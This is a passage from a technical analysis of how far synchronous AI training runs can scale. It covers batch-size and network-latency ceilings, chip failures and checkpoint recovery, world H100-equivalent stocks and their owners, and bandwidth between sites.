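Both results also exceed what developers could afford. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. If developers can increase the batch size as fast as Zhang and colleagues' law predicts, the budget will limit the run before the batch size does. If the plateau of 17 million tokens in the OLMo experiments holds for larger models, the baseline is too optimistic, because it already assumes a batch of 27 million.

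### The weakest assumptions

Most of the other assumptions make the ceilings too high. The table of ceilings is for dense models, but many developers now train mixture-of-experts models. If a trillion-parameter model sends each token through one-sixteenth of its weights, its ceiling in the 591-token row falls from 190,000 H100s to about 12,000. The simulation offsets part of this drop by assuming that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of experts, a rule that no published measurement supports.

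Assuming 20 tokens per parameter also makes the ceiling for a three-month run too high. Meta's scaling experiments pointed to about 16.5 trillion tokens for a model of 402 billion parameters, or 41 per parameter. With the same total compute, a model trained at that ratio has about 30 percent fewer parameters, so about 30 percent fewer chips can share its layers. The additional tokens should allow a somewhat larger batch, which by the law of Zhang and colleagues would recover a little less than half of the loss. Falcon-180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, was close to the assumed ratio.

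The most doubtful hardware assumption is that communication and arithmetic overlap perfectly. With no overlap, the 80 percent test would cut the ceilings to a sixteenth, and real runs fall between these two cases. Doubling the side of the smallest block cuts the number of nodes per layer to a quarter, which also shrinks the largest model that can finish in three months. Together, these effects cut the total compute of the largest three-month run 16-fold.

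The depth assumption is also weak. If depth grew as it did in the Chinchilla models, the 12.5-trillion-parameter model would have about 300 layers instead of 100, and the ceilings in the table would fall by a third for the smaller model and by two-thirds for the larger one.

The batch size is the only major input that could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Muon may allow batches larger than the high case, while the OLMo plateau would rule out the high case. This uncertainty matters more than most of the others because the ceiling for a three-month run grows with the square of the batch size.

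### Common mistakes

A microbatch occupies only one pipeline stage at a time, so the stages must share the microbatches. A frequent error is to count the pipeline twice by dividing the batch into microbatches and then multiplying their number by the number of stages, as if each microbatch could keep a whole pipeline busy. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would give 2,048 sequences × 16 stages × 8 chips, or 262,144 chips, 16 times the actual number. In the 12.5-trillion-parameter example, the same error would multiply the ceiling by 200 (100 for the stages times 2 for the two microbatches that each stage needs).

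Batch sizes in tokens and in sequences are also easy to confuse, because papers seldom label them clearly. Falcon's settings list a batch size of 2,048, which is in sequences. The Llama paper mentions an increase to "8M sequences of 8,192 tokens", which would literally be about 65 billion tokens. Meta meant 8 million tokens, or about 1,000 sequences.

The law of Zhang and colleagues has caused similar confusion. With its coefficient of 22.91, it gives the batch size in 512-token sequences. Epoch AI's equivalent version uses 17.75 because it counts both the training data and the batch in tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the law to choose batch sizes and describes the result in tokens, but with the coefficient 22.91. If the training data is in tokens too, the batch comes out 29 percent too large, which would use up the 20 percent the paper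 subtracts as a safety margin.

Two more conventions in hardware specifications can cause errors. Manufacturers state speeds in FLOP, while the formula uses multiply-accumulates, each of which is two FLOP. Entering the FLOP figure doubles both the side of the smallest block and the minimum number of tokens, which makes the ceiling one-eighth as high as it should be. Nvidia usually states link speeds for both directions together, as does Erdil and Besiroglu's simulator, but the formula uses the speed in one direction. Entering the combined figure halves the side of the block and makes the ceiling four times as high as it should be.

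## Network delay and hardware failures in very large runs

The formula for the ceiling assumes that messages arrive without delay and that chips never break. Accounting for delay and failures barely changes the ceilings for H100s, because those runs reach the limits of batch size and bandwidth first. Delay lowers one of the ceilings for 72-chip racks. Failures are the more pressing problem, because runs on 16,000 chips already lose time to them and they become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips.

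### The latency wall

In the simplified model of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, each layer requires two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass, and each must finish before the next can start. If every multiplication and the exchange that follows it take at least a fixed delay, however small the piece of work, then a training step lasts at least 4 × layers × delay. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the number of steps is 20 × parameters / batch size. The run can therefore finish on time only if

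4 × layers × delay ≤ training time × batch size / (20 × parameters)

The left side is the shortest time a step can take, and the right side is the time available for each step. The number of chips does not appear on either side, so adding chips can't help a run that fails this test.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a delay of 9 microseconds, of which 4.5 microseconds is the minimum for a multiplication and the rest is an allowance for the network. The allowance is optimistic, given that they also cite a delay of about 10 microseconds for one exchange among the eight chips of a single node.

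With 120 layers, the shortest step takes 4.3 milliseconds, so 1.8 billion steps fit into 90 days. At 4 million tokens per step, the run processes 7.2 quadrillion tokens, enough for a model of about 360 trillion parameters. Training it takes 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers and put the limit, which they call the latency wall, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Two billion H100s would need three months at full speed to do that much computation, but at the latency wall most chips would be idle most of the time.

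Chips start to sit idle well before a run reaches the limit set by network delay. In an efficient pipeline with one layer per stage, each stage handles two microbatches per layer of the model. Each microbatch takes six multiplications (two forward and four backward), and each multiplication takes at least one network delay. A step therefore lasts at least 12 × layers × delay, three times the minimum. The largest model that can finish training on time is then a third as large as at the limit and takes a ninth of the compute, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 100 layers. That is still more than 100 times the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which data movement starts to lower the utilization of H100s.

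These results depend heavily on depth, because the compute at the wall is inversely proportional to the square of the number of layers. If depth follows the rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted to the Chinchilla models, a batch of 4 million tokens allows a model of only about 85 trillion parameters, with 500 layers. The wall then falls to about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which about 110 million H100s could perform in three months.

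### Longer delays between nodes

In a 2024 analysis of whether training runs can keep growing through 2030, Epoch AI used longer delays to calculate the limit that network delay sets on a training run. It counted four multiplications per layer in each direction because it did not merge the attention layers with the feed-forward layers. Within one node, each multiplication and its exchange of data take about 14 microseconds, so each layer adds at least 110 microseconds to a step. Epoch AI rounded this to 120 microseconds and assumed a batch of 60 million tokens, a nine-month run and a number of layers that grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Under these assumptions, the largest model has 700 trillion parameters and takes 6 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. These figures imply about 850 layers.

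A cluster that large can't keep its exchanges within nodes. Messages between nodes pass through a hierarchy of switches, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes in the exchange. Epoch AI's example is the cluster that could train the largest possible model in nine months, using about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. It has 300 million H100s, and 2,000 chips share each matrix. Each exchange involves about 16 nodes and takes 50 microseconds, including the multiplication. Each layer adds 400 microseconds to a step, 11 times as much as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume.

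The 300 million figure therefore applies to a long run with a large batch. In a three-month run with a batch of 17 million tokens, the same delay per layer would stop progress at about 25 million H100s.

### Which limit comes first

The table shows the smallest batch that would let a given number of H100s finish a three-month run, with each limit applied separately. The model is as large as the chips can train in that time at full speed, and its depth follows the Chinchilla rule. The last two columns use the ceiling formula for H100s on InfiniBand.

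| H100s | Parameters | Layers | Delay of 36 µs per layer | Delay of 400 µs per layer | Data movement, microbatches of 591 tokens | Data movement, whole sequences of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 trillion | 270 | 0.2 million | 2 million | 7 million | 95 million |
| 10 million | 25 trillion | 370 | 0.9 million | 10 million | 29 million | 410 million |
| 100 million | 80 trillion | 500 | 4 million | 41 million | 130 million | 1.8 billion |

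At one, ten and a hundred million H100s, data movement requires a larger batch than delay does, so it limits the run first. A batch of 17 million tokens is enough for a million H100s only if developers can split sequences into pieces of about 600 tokens. Even with that splitting, ten million H100s would need a batch of 29 million tokens, and a hundred million would need more than twice the high case of 60 million.

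The order can change with other hardware. A quick check is to compare the network delay with the time a node takes to multiply its smallest useful block of weights by its smallest useful number of tokens. An H100 node needs 697 million × 591 multiply-accumulates, which take 104 microseconds at full speed, 12 times the 9-microsecond delay. For a GB300 rack, the same calculation gives only 7.7 microseconds, which is less than the delay.

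The ceiling of 13 million GB300 chips for a model of 12.5 trillion parameters is therefore slightly too high. With a delay of 9 microseconds it falls to about 11 million, and longer delays between racks lower it much further. The ceiling of 990,000 chips with whole sequences still holds, because each multiplication then takes about 100 microseconds. A larger batch doesn't change either result, since it raises both limits by the same proportion.

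### How one failed chip stops the others

A broken chip holds up all the others, because they need its results to finish the step. They can't continue without it, because the standard communication software fixes the list of participating chips at the start. Usually the whole job stops, replaces the faulty server, reconnects and reloads the last checkpoint. The work done since that checkpoint is lost.

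The best-known record of failures comes from Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* reports 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, as well as 47 planned interruptions. That is about one failure every three hours, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. If failures are independent, their frequency grows in proportion to the number of chips. At the same rate per chip, a run would have a failure every 30 minutes on 100,000 chips, every three minutes on a million, and every 18 seconds on ten million.

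The failure rate is uncertain by almost a factor of three. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips per server, that is one per 83,000 chip-hours, a lower rate than in the Llama run. But the paper also estimates a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, or one per 30,000 chip-hours.

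Failure rates are high early in the life of a new generation of hardware and drop significantly later, according to a remark in *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made summary of an April 2025 conversation among OpenAI staff. The Llama figure comes from a cluster in its stable phase, according to Epoch AI, so a run on brand-new chips could have more failures.

### The cost of checkpoints and restarts

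Saving checkpoints often costs time, but saving them rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If saving takes time c, the interval between checkpoints is t, the average time between failures is M and a restart takes time r, then

share of time lost = c/t + t/(2M) + r/M

The middle term assumes that failures occur, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when t = √(2cM), a result from a 1974 paper by Young.

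Epoch AI calculated how much time checkpoints and repeated work would take up in the Llama run. A checkpoint stores three four-byte numbers for each of the model's 405 billion parameters, or 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage could take in 2 terabytes per second, so saving a checkpoint takes 2.4 seconds. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about four minutes, and checkpoints and repeated work together take up 2.1 percent of the time.

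Epoch AI describes this figure as covering failure recovery, but its formula has no term for the restart. Loading a checkpoint takes about five minutes by Epoch AI's estimate, much longer than saving one, because each of the 128 replicas must read its own copy. Loading adds another 2.8 percent. The table applies the formula to larger clusters, with model size and storage speed unchanged.

| H100s | Time between failures | Best interval between checkpoints | Lost to checkpoints and repeated work | Lost to five-minute restarts |
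|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 3.9 minutes | 2.1 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 5.2 percent | 17 percent |
| 1 million | 3 minutes | 30 seconds | 16 percent | No steady progress |

On a million chips, most restarts would fail before they finished. The time spent writing checkpoints would still be tolerable at that size. Epoch AI calculates that it becomes prohibitive only at about 70 million chips, when saving one takes as long as the average time between failures.

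Chips can save faster by copying their state into one another's memory instead of writing it to storage. In the Llama run, each chip had only about 4 gigabytes to save. Sending this to four other chips at 50 gigabytes per second would take 0.32 seconds, which by the same reasoning raises Epoch AI's limit to about 560 million chips. A run loses its state only if every chip holding a copy fails before the next save. By Epoch AI's formula, a 60-day run on a million chips with 10-second steps would have about a 1 in 20 chance of losing its state with two copies, and about a one in tens of millions chance with three. The formula assumes that chips fail independently, so it doesn't cover a power cut that takes out a whole rack. Developers can protect against that by spreading the copies over several racks, but they still need occasional checkpoints in storage in case the whole site fails.

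Replacement servers must also be available immediately. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster of a million chips would lose 20 servers an hour. If each replacement takes a day, 480 spare servers, about 0.4 percent of the cluster, are enough. These calculations show that neither storage nor spare servers need limit a run of a million chips, but they leave out the time needed to restart the whole cluster.

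### Restarting 100,000 chips

Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting takes longer on larger clusters. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's optimized software. Getting new chips from the cluster manager could take up to five minutes, though keeping a few on standby shortened this. The first training step after a restart could last several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for an ordinary step.

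Failures take up only 3 to 5 percent of the time in a run on 32,000 chips. On 100,000 chips, a restart takes up to 10 minutes, so a failure every 18 minutes can leave only 8 minutes of training in each 18, or 44 percent.

Under Meta's remedy, a chip failure takes only that chip's replica offline, and the others keep training with a slightly smaller batch. Once the failed replica has replacement chips, it copies the current state from the memory of the healthy replicas while they work on the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zeros and receives the combined gradient of the others, which gives it the same weights as they have, and it participates fully from the following step. The replicas still wait for one another at each step, so training remains synchronous and the ceiling still applies.

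Salpekar and colleagues tested this once at full scale, on about 98,000 H100s in four data center buildings. They divided the chips into 12 replicas of 8,192 and trained a dense model with several trillion parameters. Each chip sustained about 450 trillion FLOP per second, the same as without the fault-tolerance software. If the model had 3 trillion parameters, a 20-second step at that speed would process about 49 million tokens. Meta therefore seems to have tried batches near the high case of 60 million, at least in a short test.

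When the team shut down one replica on purpose, the whole run stalled for about three minutes, then for another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. A software bug and a system that smooths changes in power use caused 90 seconds of the first stall. The team has since fixed the bug and found a way around the power problem, which would cut the total stall to about three minutes per failure and let the run train effectively 80 percent of the time. (The paper's formula contains 11/18, but 80 percent requires 11/12, the share of replicas still running.) With the stalls as measured, the figure would be about 72 percent.

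Losing replicas also changes the batch size from step to step. To test whether this harms the model, the team trained mixture-of-experts models on 500 billion tokens using 256 chips and removed up to three replicas at a time, in some cases for thousands of steps. The loss and test scores fluctuated temporarily but returned to those of an undisturbed run. Lowering the learning rate with the square root of the number of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations. These models had only 3 billion active parameters, so the evidence for much larger ones is indirect.

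Other companies have published less. Google's Gemini 2.5 report, which Salpekar and colleagues quote, says that training continues automatically on fewer groups of TPUs after a local failure, but gives no further details. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports a three-month job on 9,600 chips that spent 97 percent of its time training effectively. That job was about a tenth the size of Meta's test.

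### Network faults and slow chips

Araujo, Chow and colleagues point out in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* that every exchange between chips lasts as long as its slowest transfer. One congested or broken link therefore delays every chip, even if no chip has failed. The paper describes MRC, a protocol that OpenAI developed with Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using any path that loses data.

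OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that MRC routes around a failed link within microseconds, while a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds. During one training run, several links between switches dropped out and came back every minute without measurably slowing the job. OpenAI also rebooted four switches while training a recent model, without coordinating with the team running the job. Before MRC, losing the link between a chip's network adapter and its first switch would crash the whole job. Now the adapter has eight smaller links, and losing one reduces that chip's bandwidth by an eighth.

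The protocol also reduces delay. By dividing each connection into eight parallel ones, the designers can link about 131,000 chips with two layers of switches instead of the conventional three or four, so a message passes through at most three switches instead of five or seven. Araujo and colleagues report that OpenAI has run a training job on 75,000 chips with MRC.

MRC cannot repair a broken chip, and Meta's records suggest that chips and servers cause more interruptions than the network does. Of 678 interruptions in the job on 32,000 chips, faults in the chips' main memory caused 23 percent, faults in devices attached to the servers' internal connections caused 18 percent, and network switches and cables caused 5 percent. OpenAI's earlier network evidently caused more trouble than Meta's, so the benefit of a better network depends on how badly the old one performed.

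Slow chips are harder to find because the whole run slows down with them. Salpekar and colleagues find them by measuring how long each chip spends in exchanges, since the slowest chip arrives last and waits least. They also built a tool that identifies the server responsible when a job hangs. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it picked the right server 97.8 percent of the time and otherwise narrowed the search to a few candidates.

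Some chips make arithmetic errors without reporting any fault. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to numerical errors on seven servers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. To find such servers, Meta now trains on individual servers with every source of randomness removed and compares the results.

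### From 100,000 to 10 million chips

At the failure rate of the Llama run, a million chips would have a failure every three minutes. Meta's method still stalls the whole run for about three minutes per failure, so it would leave almost no time for training. To lose no more than a tenth of the time, developers would have to cut each stall to about 18 seconds on a million chips and to less than two seconds on ten million. Most of the present stall comes from waiting 60 seconds to confirm a failure and from the slow first step after a replica rejoins. Salpekar and colleagues expect a faster failure detector to help.

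Replica size also matters. Twelve replicas on a million chips would have 83,000 chips each, and each replica would fail about every 36 minutes and take perhaps 10 minutes to rebuild. With 122 replicas of 8,192 chips, each would fail only about every six hours, so the run would lose less than 3 percent of its capacity to rebuilding. But the batch would have to be split among ten times as many replicas, which is another reason failures are easier to manage with a large batch.

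A developer could also avoid the stalls by doing some of the work twice. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose giving each group of chips some of the other groups' data as well as its own, so that the gradient exchange can go ahead when a node fails. In simulations of up to 600,000 chips, this cut training time by 40 to 50 percent compared with ordinary replication. But it requires two to three times as much computation, so 600,000 chips would do the useful work of 200,000 to 300,000.

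Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, whose simulation ignores failures, expect the difficulties at a million chips or more to be considerable but probably manageable. Epoch AI is more confident and concludes that failures will not limit the scale of training. Checkpoint calculations support that view, but in Meta's test, recovery from failures was already a significant burden at 100,000 chips. To reach a million chips, developers have more work to do on failures than on network delay.

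OpenAI staff doubted that a much larger run would be fully synchronous. In the April 2025 conversation, someone asked whether humanity would ever do a synchronous pre-training run on 10 million or more chips. According to Deciphr AI's summary, which doesn't name the speakers, one answer was that a training run of that size would probably happen but might not be exactly a pre-training run, and another was that it would be "semi-synchronous". OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster. In a semi-synchronous run, the ceiling would apply separately to each group of chips that works in step.

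## How much of the world's chip stock one run could use

In the worked examples, the ceiling for one run ranges from 14,000 to 36 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One run could therefore use anywhere from less than a thousandth of that stock to more than all of it, depending on the model, the batch size and the smallest microbatch. With whole sequences and batches of up to 17 million tokens, the share stays below 4 percent. A run that used much more would need chips from many sites and probably from several owners.

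### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. For chips that can't calculate with 8-bit numbers, it uses the 16-bit speed. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, Google's Ironwood TPU as about 2.3 and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. A million H100-equivalents could be about 400,000 GB200s or 1.5 million Trainium2s.

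H100-equivalents don't account for memory capacity, memory bandwidth or software quality. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, because arithmetic usually limits training more than bandwidth does. But a run reaches its ceiling when arithmetic stops being the limit, so the ceiling in H100-equivalents can differ greatly between types of chip. With whole sequences and a batch of 4 million tokens, the 12.5-trillion-parameter model can use 180,000 H100s but 990,000 GB300s (about 2.5 million H100-equivalents).

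Counting H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed also favors some chips. By NVIDIA's figures, a Vera Rubin chip would count as almost nine H100s, but at 16 bits it is only about four times as fast as one. A developer training with 16-bit numbers would therefore get less than half the expected arithmetic from each H100-equivalent of Rubin chips. The ceilings in the worked examples assume 16-bit training, but the comparison is fair for the H100 and the GB200 generation because both run about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

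Peak speed is an even poorer guide to capacity for running finished models. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The stock in 2025 and 2026

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI's first full count, gives a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It was released on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In May, Epoch AI put the total at about 20 million by the end of 2025, with Nvidia accounting for over 13 million. The two totals probably differ because they cover different periods, since Epoch AI also estimates that chipmakers had sold about 16 million by the end of September 2025.

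These are chips sold, and owners need time to install them. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If they start after two quarters, about 12 million were.

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

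These growth rates suggest a total of roughly 49 to 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Chipmakers sold about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, raising the total from 16 million to 20 million. If sales grew 2.5-fold per year, or about 26 percent per quarter, they would have been about 5, 6.3 and 8 million in the next three quarters, bringing the total to about 39 million by the end of September 2026. Another 10 million in the last quarter would bring it to about 49 million. If the whole stock instead grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach 52 million.

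Broadcom's shipments offer a loose check on the estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the company shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before. That is about a quarter of the 8 million estimated for July to September. Google, which uses or rents out most of these chips, owned about a quarter of the world's capacity in 2025.

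Assuming that chips take a quarter to install, about 40 million H100-equivalents were running in December 2026. This estimate relies on extrapolation and could be wrong by 10 million in either direction. The comparisons below use it and the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in its own TPUs, and Meta owned about 2.3 million. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

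OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google rents out much of what it owns. The table therefore shows the capacity that five leading developers used, rather than owned, in December 2025. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives 90 percent ranges.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range | Share of 20 million |
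|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3% |

The figure for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave almost the same number, 1.64 million. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their chips between AI research and other businesses.

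The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million running at the time. None of them could have put its whole share into one run without shutting down its products. OpenAI split its 2025 computing capacity about evenly between serving users and R&D. In 2024, most of its R&D computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Leading developers are growing faster than the market. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025. In an Epoch AI example, two companies together start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

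### The largest sites

According to Epoch AI, the largest single site in May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July, and by November Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center. If Colossus 2 reached its planned size, it holds less than 3 percent of the 40 million H100-equivalents running in December 2026.

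Developers plan much larger sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that one site would have 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and that two would have 3.5 and 3.7 million around the turn of 2028. The total stock will also have grown by then, so these sites may not hold a larger share of it than Colossus 2 does now.

Most capacity is in smaller sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites that held about 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, an average of about half a percent each. One reason is the amount of electricity that large sites need. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, which Epoch AI lists at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. The chips in Epoch AI's January count would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling.

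### Ceilings as a share of the stock

The next table divides the ceilings for H100s on InfiniBand by the two stocks. The models are dense and have 100 layers.

| Parameters | Smallest microbatch | Stock of H100-equivalents | 4 million tokens per batch | 17 million | 60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 8,192 tokens | 20 million | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 8,192 tokens | 40 million | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
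| 1 trillion | 591 tokens | 20 million | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 1 trillion | 591 tokens | 40 million | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| 12.5 trillion | 8,192 tokens | 20 million | 0.9% | 4% | 13% |
| 12.5 trillion | 8,192 tokens | 40 million | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| 12.5 trillion | 591 tokens | 20 million | 12% | 50% | 180% |
| 12.5 trillion | 591 tokens | 40 million | 6% | 25% | 90% |

The highest ceiling, 36 million H100s, was far more than the stock at the end of 2025 but a little less than the estimated stock a year later. Each ceiling's share of the stock halves whenever the stock doubles, unless developers raise the ceiling by finding ways to use larger batches or by buying chips with faster links.

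The largest shares in the table are for very short runs. At full speed, 36 million H100s would train the 12.5-trillion-parameter model in six days, and 2.9 million would train the trillion-parameter model in about 12 hours. A developer with that many chips and three months would train a larger model. With whole sequences, the largest three-month run would use 0.03 percent of 40 million H100s at a batch of 4 million tokens, 0.6 percent at 17 million and 7 percent at 60 million. Colossus 2 alone could supply the chips for the runs at the two smaller batch sizes.

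If developers could cut microbatches to about 600 tokens, a batch of 17 million tokens would be enough to train a model with about 53 trillion parameters for three months on about 44 million H100s. That is slightly more chips than the world's whole stock in December 2026, so at this batch size one run could use anywhere from less than 1 percent of the world's chips to all of them, depending on the smallest useful microbatch.

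Newer chips raise the shares too. With whole sequences and a batch of 4 million tokens, the 12.5-trillion-parameter model could use about 6 percent of the stock in late 2026 if it ran on GB300s, compared with 0.5 percent on H100s. With the smaller microbatches, the ceiling after allowing for network delay is about 11 million GB300s. That is about 28 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the H100-equivalent total of all the chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

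### A check by total compute

A stock of 20 million H100s running at full speed for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 16-bit precision, and a stock of 40 million would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁹. These totals are about 8 and 16 times the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which utilization drops below 80 percent in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline simulation.

A developer could still add chips beyond that limit, which corresponds to about 2.6 million H100s. If utilization falls with the cube root of the number of chips, 20 million H100s would do about four times as much work as 2.6 million, with nearly eight times as many chips.

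With the law of Zhang and colleagues, the limit rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 19 times what the 2025 stock could do in three months and about 10 times what the 2026 stock could do. But a run that used the whole 2025 stock for three months, or 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would need a very large batch. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with that much compute would have about 36 trillion parameters and train on about 730 trillion tokens. For a run of that length, the law gives a critical batch size of about 170 million tokens, nearly three times the high case of 60 million and ten times the OLMo plateau.

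### Pooling chips from different owners

No single owner has enough chips for the larger ceilings. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could have supplied a run on 2.4 million H100s, but only by withdrawing about half its chips from its cloud customers and its own products. A run on 10 million would have needed all the chips of at least two or three of the largest companies. Developers can, to some extent, rent chips from several companies. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. Chips in China would be harder to add, and a pool limited to the United States could reach at most about 72 percent of the world's stock.

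The chips also differ in speed. In a synchronous run with equal shares of work, a GB200 would finish its part in about a quarter of the time a Trainium2 takes, then wait for the rest of each step. The developer can avoid this by building each replica from one kind of chip and giving the GB200 replicas nearly four times as many sequences as the Trainium2 replicas. This wastes little computing time when the batch contains thousands of sequences. In the 4-million-token case, the batch has only 512 sequences, so the shares are harder to balance, especially if each replica needs many sequences to fill its pipeline.

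Anthropic would face this problem within its own fleet. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Anthropic's electrical capacity in 2025 went to Trainium2 chips and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs. Each kind has its own software and its own smallest useful block of weights, so Anthropic would have to split the model differently on each kind and still get gradients that match closely enough to combine.

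### Distance between sites

A replica is hard to spread over distant sites, because its chips exchange data at every layer. When 2.4 million H100s train the 12.5-trillion-parameter model, each of the 34 replicas uses about 71,000 chips. The run could therefore occupy up to 34 sites, which would have to combine their gradients at every step.

Step time determines how hard this is. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the run needs about 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP per step, which takes 2.4 million H100s about 0.13 seconds at full speed. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip between sites 10,000 kilometers apart takes at least 0.1 seconds. If the chips wait for that round trip after each step, the step takes 0.23 seconds and the run slows to just over half speed. Between sites 4,000 kilometers apart, about the width of the United States, the round trip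 takes 0.04 seconds and the run keeps about three-quarters of its speed.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle than the delay. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 25 terabytes. With two sites, each must send and receive 25 terabytes at every step. As the number of sites grows, the traffic per site approaches twice that, because each site must contribute its part of the sums and then collect the results.

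The bandwidth this requires doesn't depend on the size of the model. For a run with a total speed of C FLOP per second, a dense model of P parameters and a batch of b tokens, a step takes 6Pb/C seconds. Each of two sites must send 2P bytes in that time, so it needs

2P / (6Pb/C) = C/(3b) bytes per second

in each direction. A larger model has a larger gradient, but its steps take longer in the same proportion. The table gives the result in terabits per second for chips at full speed, assuming that the exchange can take up the whole step. If the chips run at 40 percent of full speed, the required bandwidth is 40 percent as large.

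| H100s in the run | 4 million tokens per batch | 17 million | 60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 630 | 160 | 44 |
| 2.4 million | 1,500 | 380 | 110 |
| 20 million | 13,000 | 3,100 | 880 |
| 40 million | 25,000 | 6,300 | 1,800 |

A pair of optical fibers carries a few tens of terabits per second, and the largest undersea cables carry a few hundred in total. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the run on 2.4 million H100s would need several dozen fiber pairs between its two sites. That is possible on land, where one cable can hold hundreds of fibers, but a run divided between continents would need the full capacity of several of the largest undersea cables.

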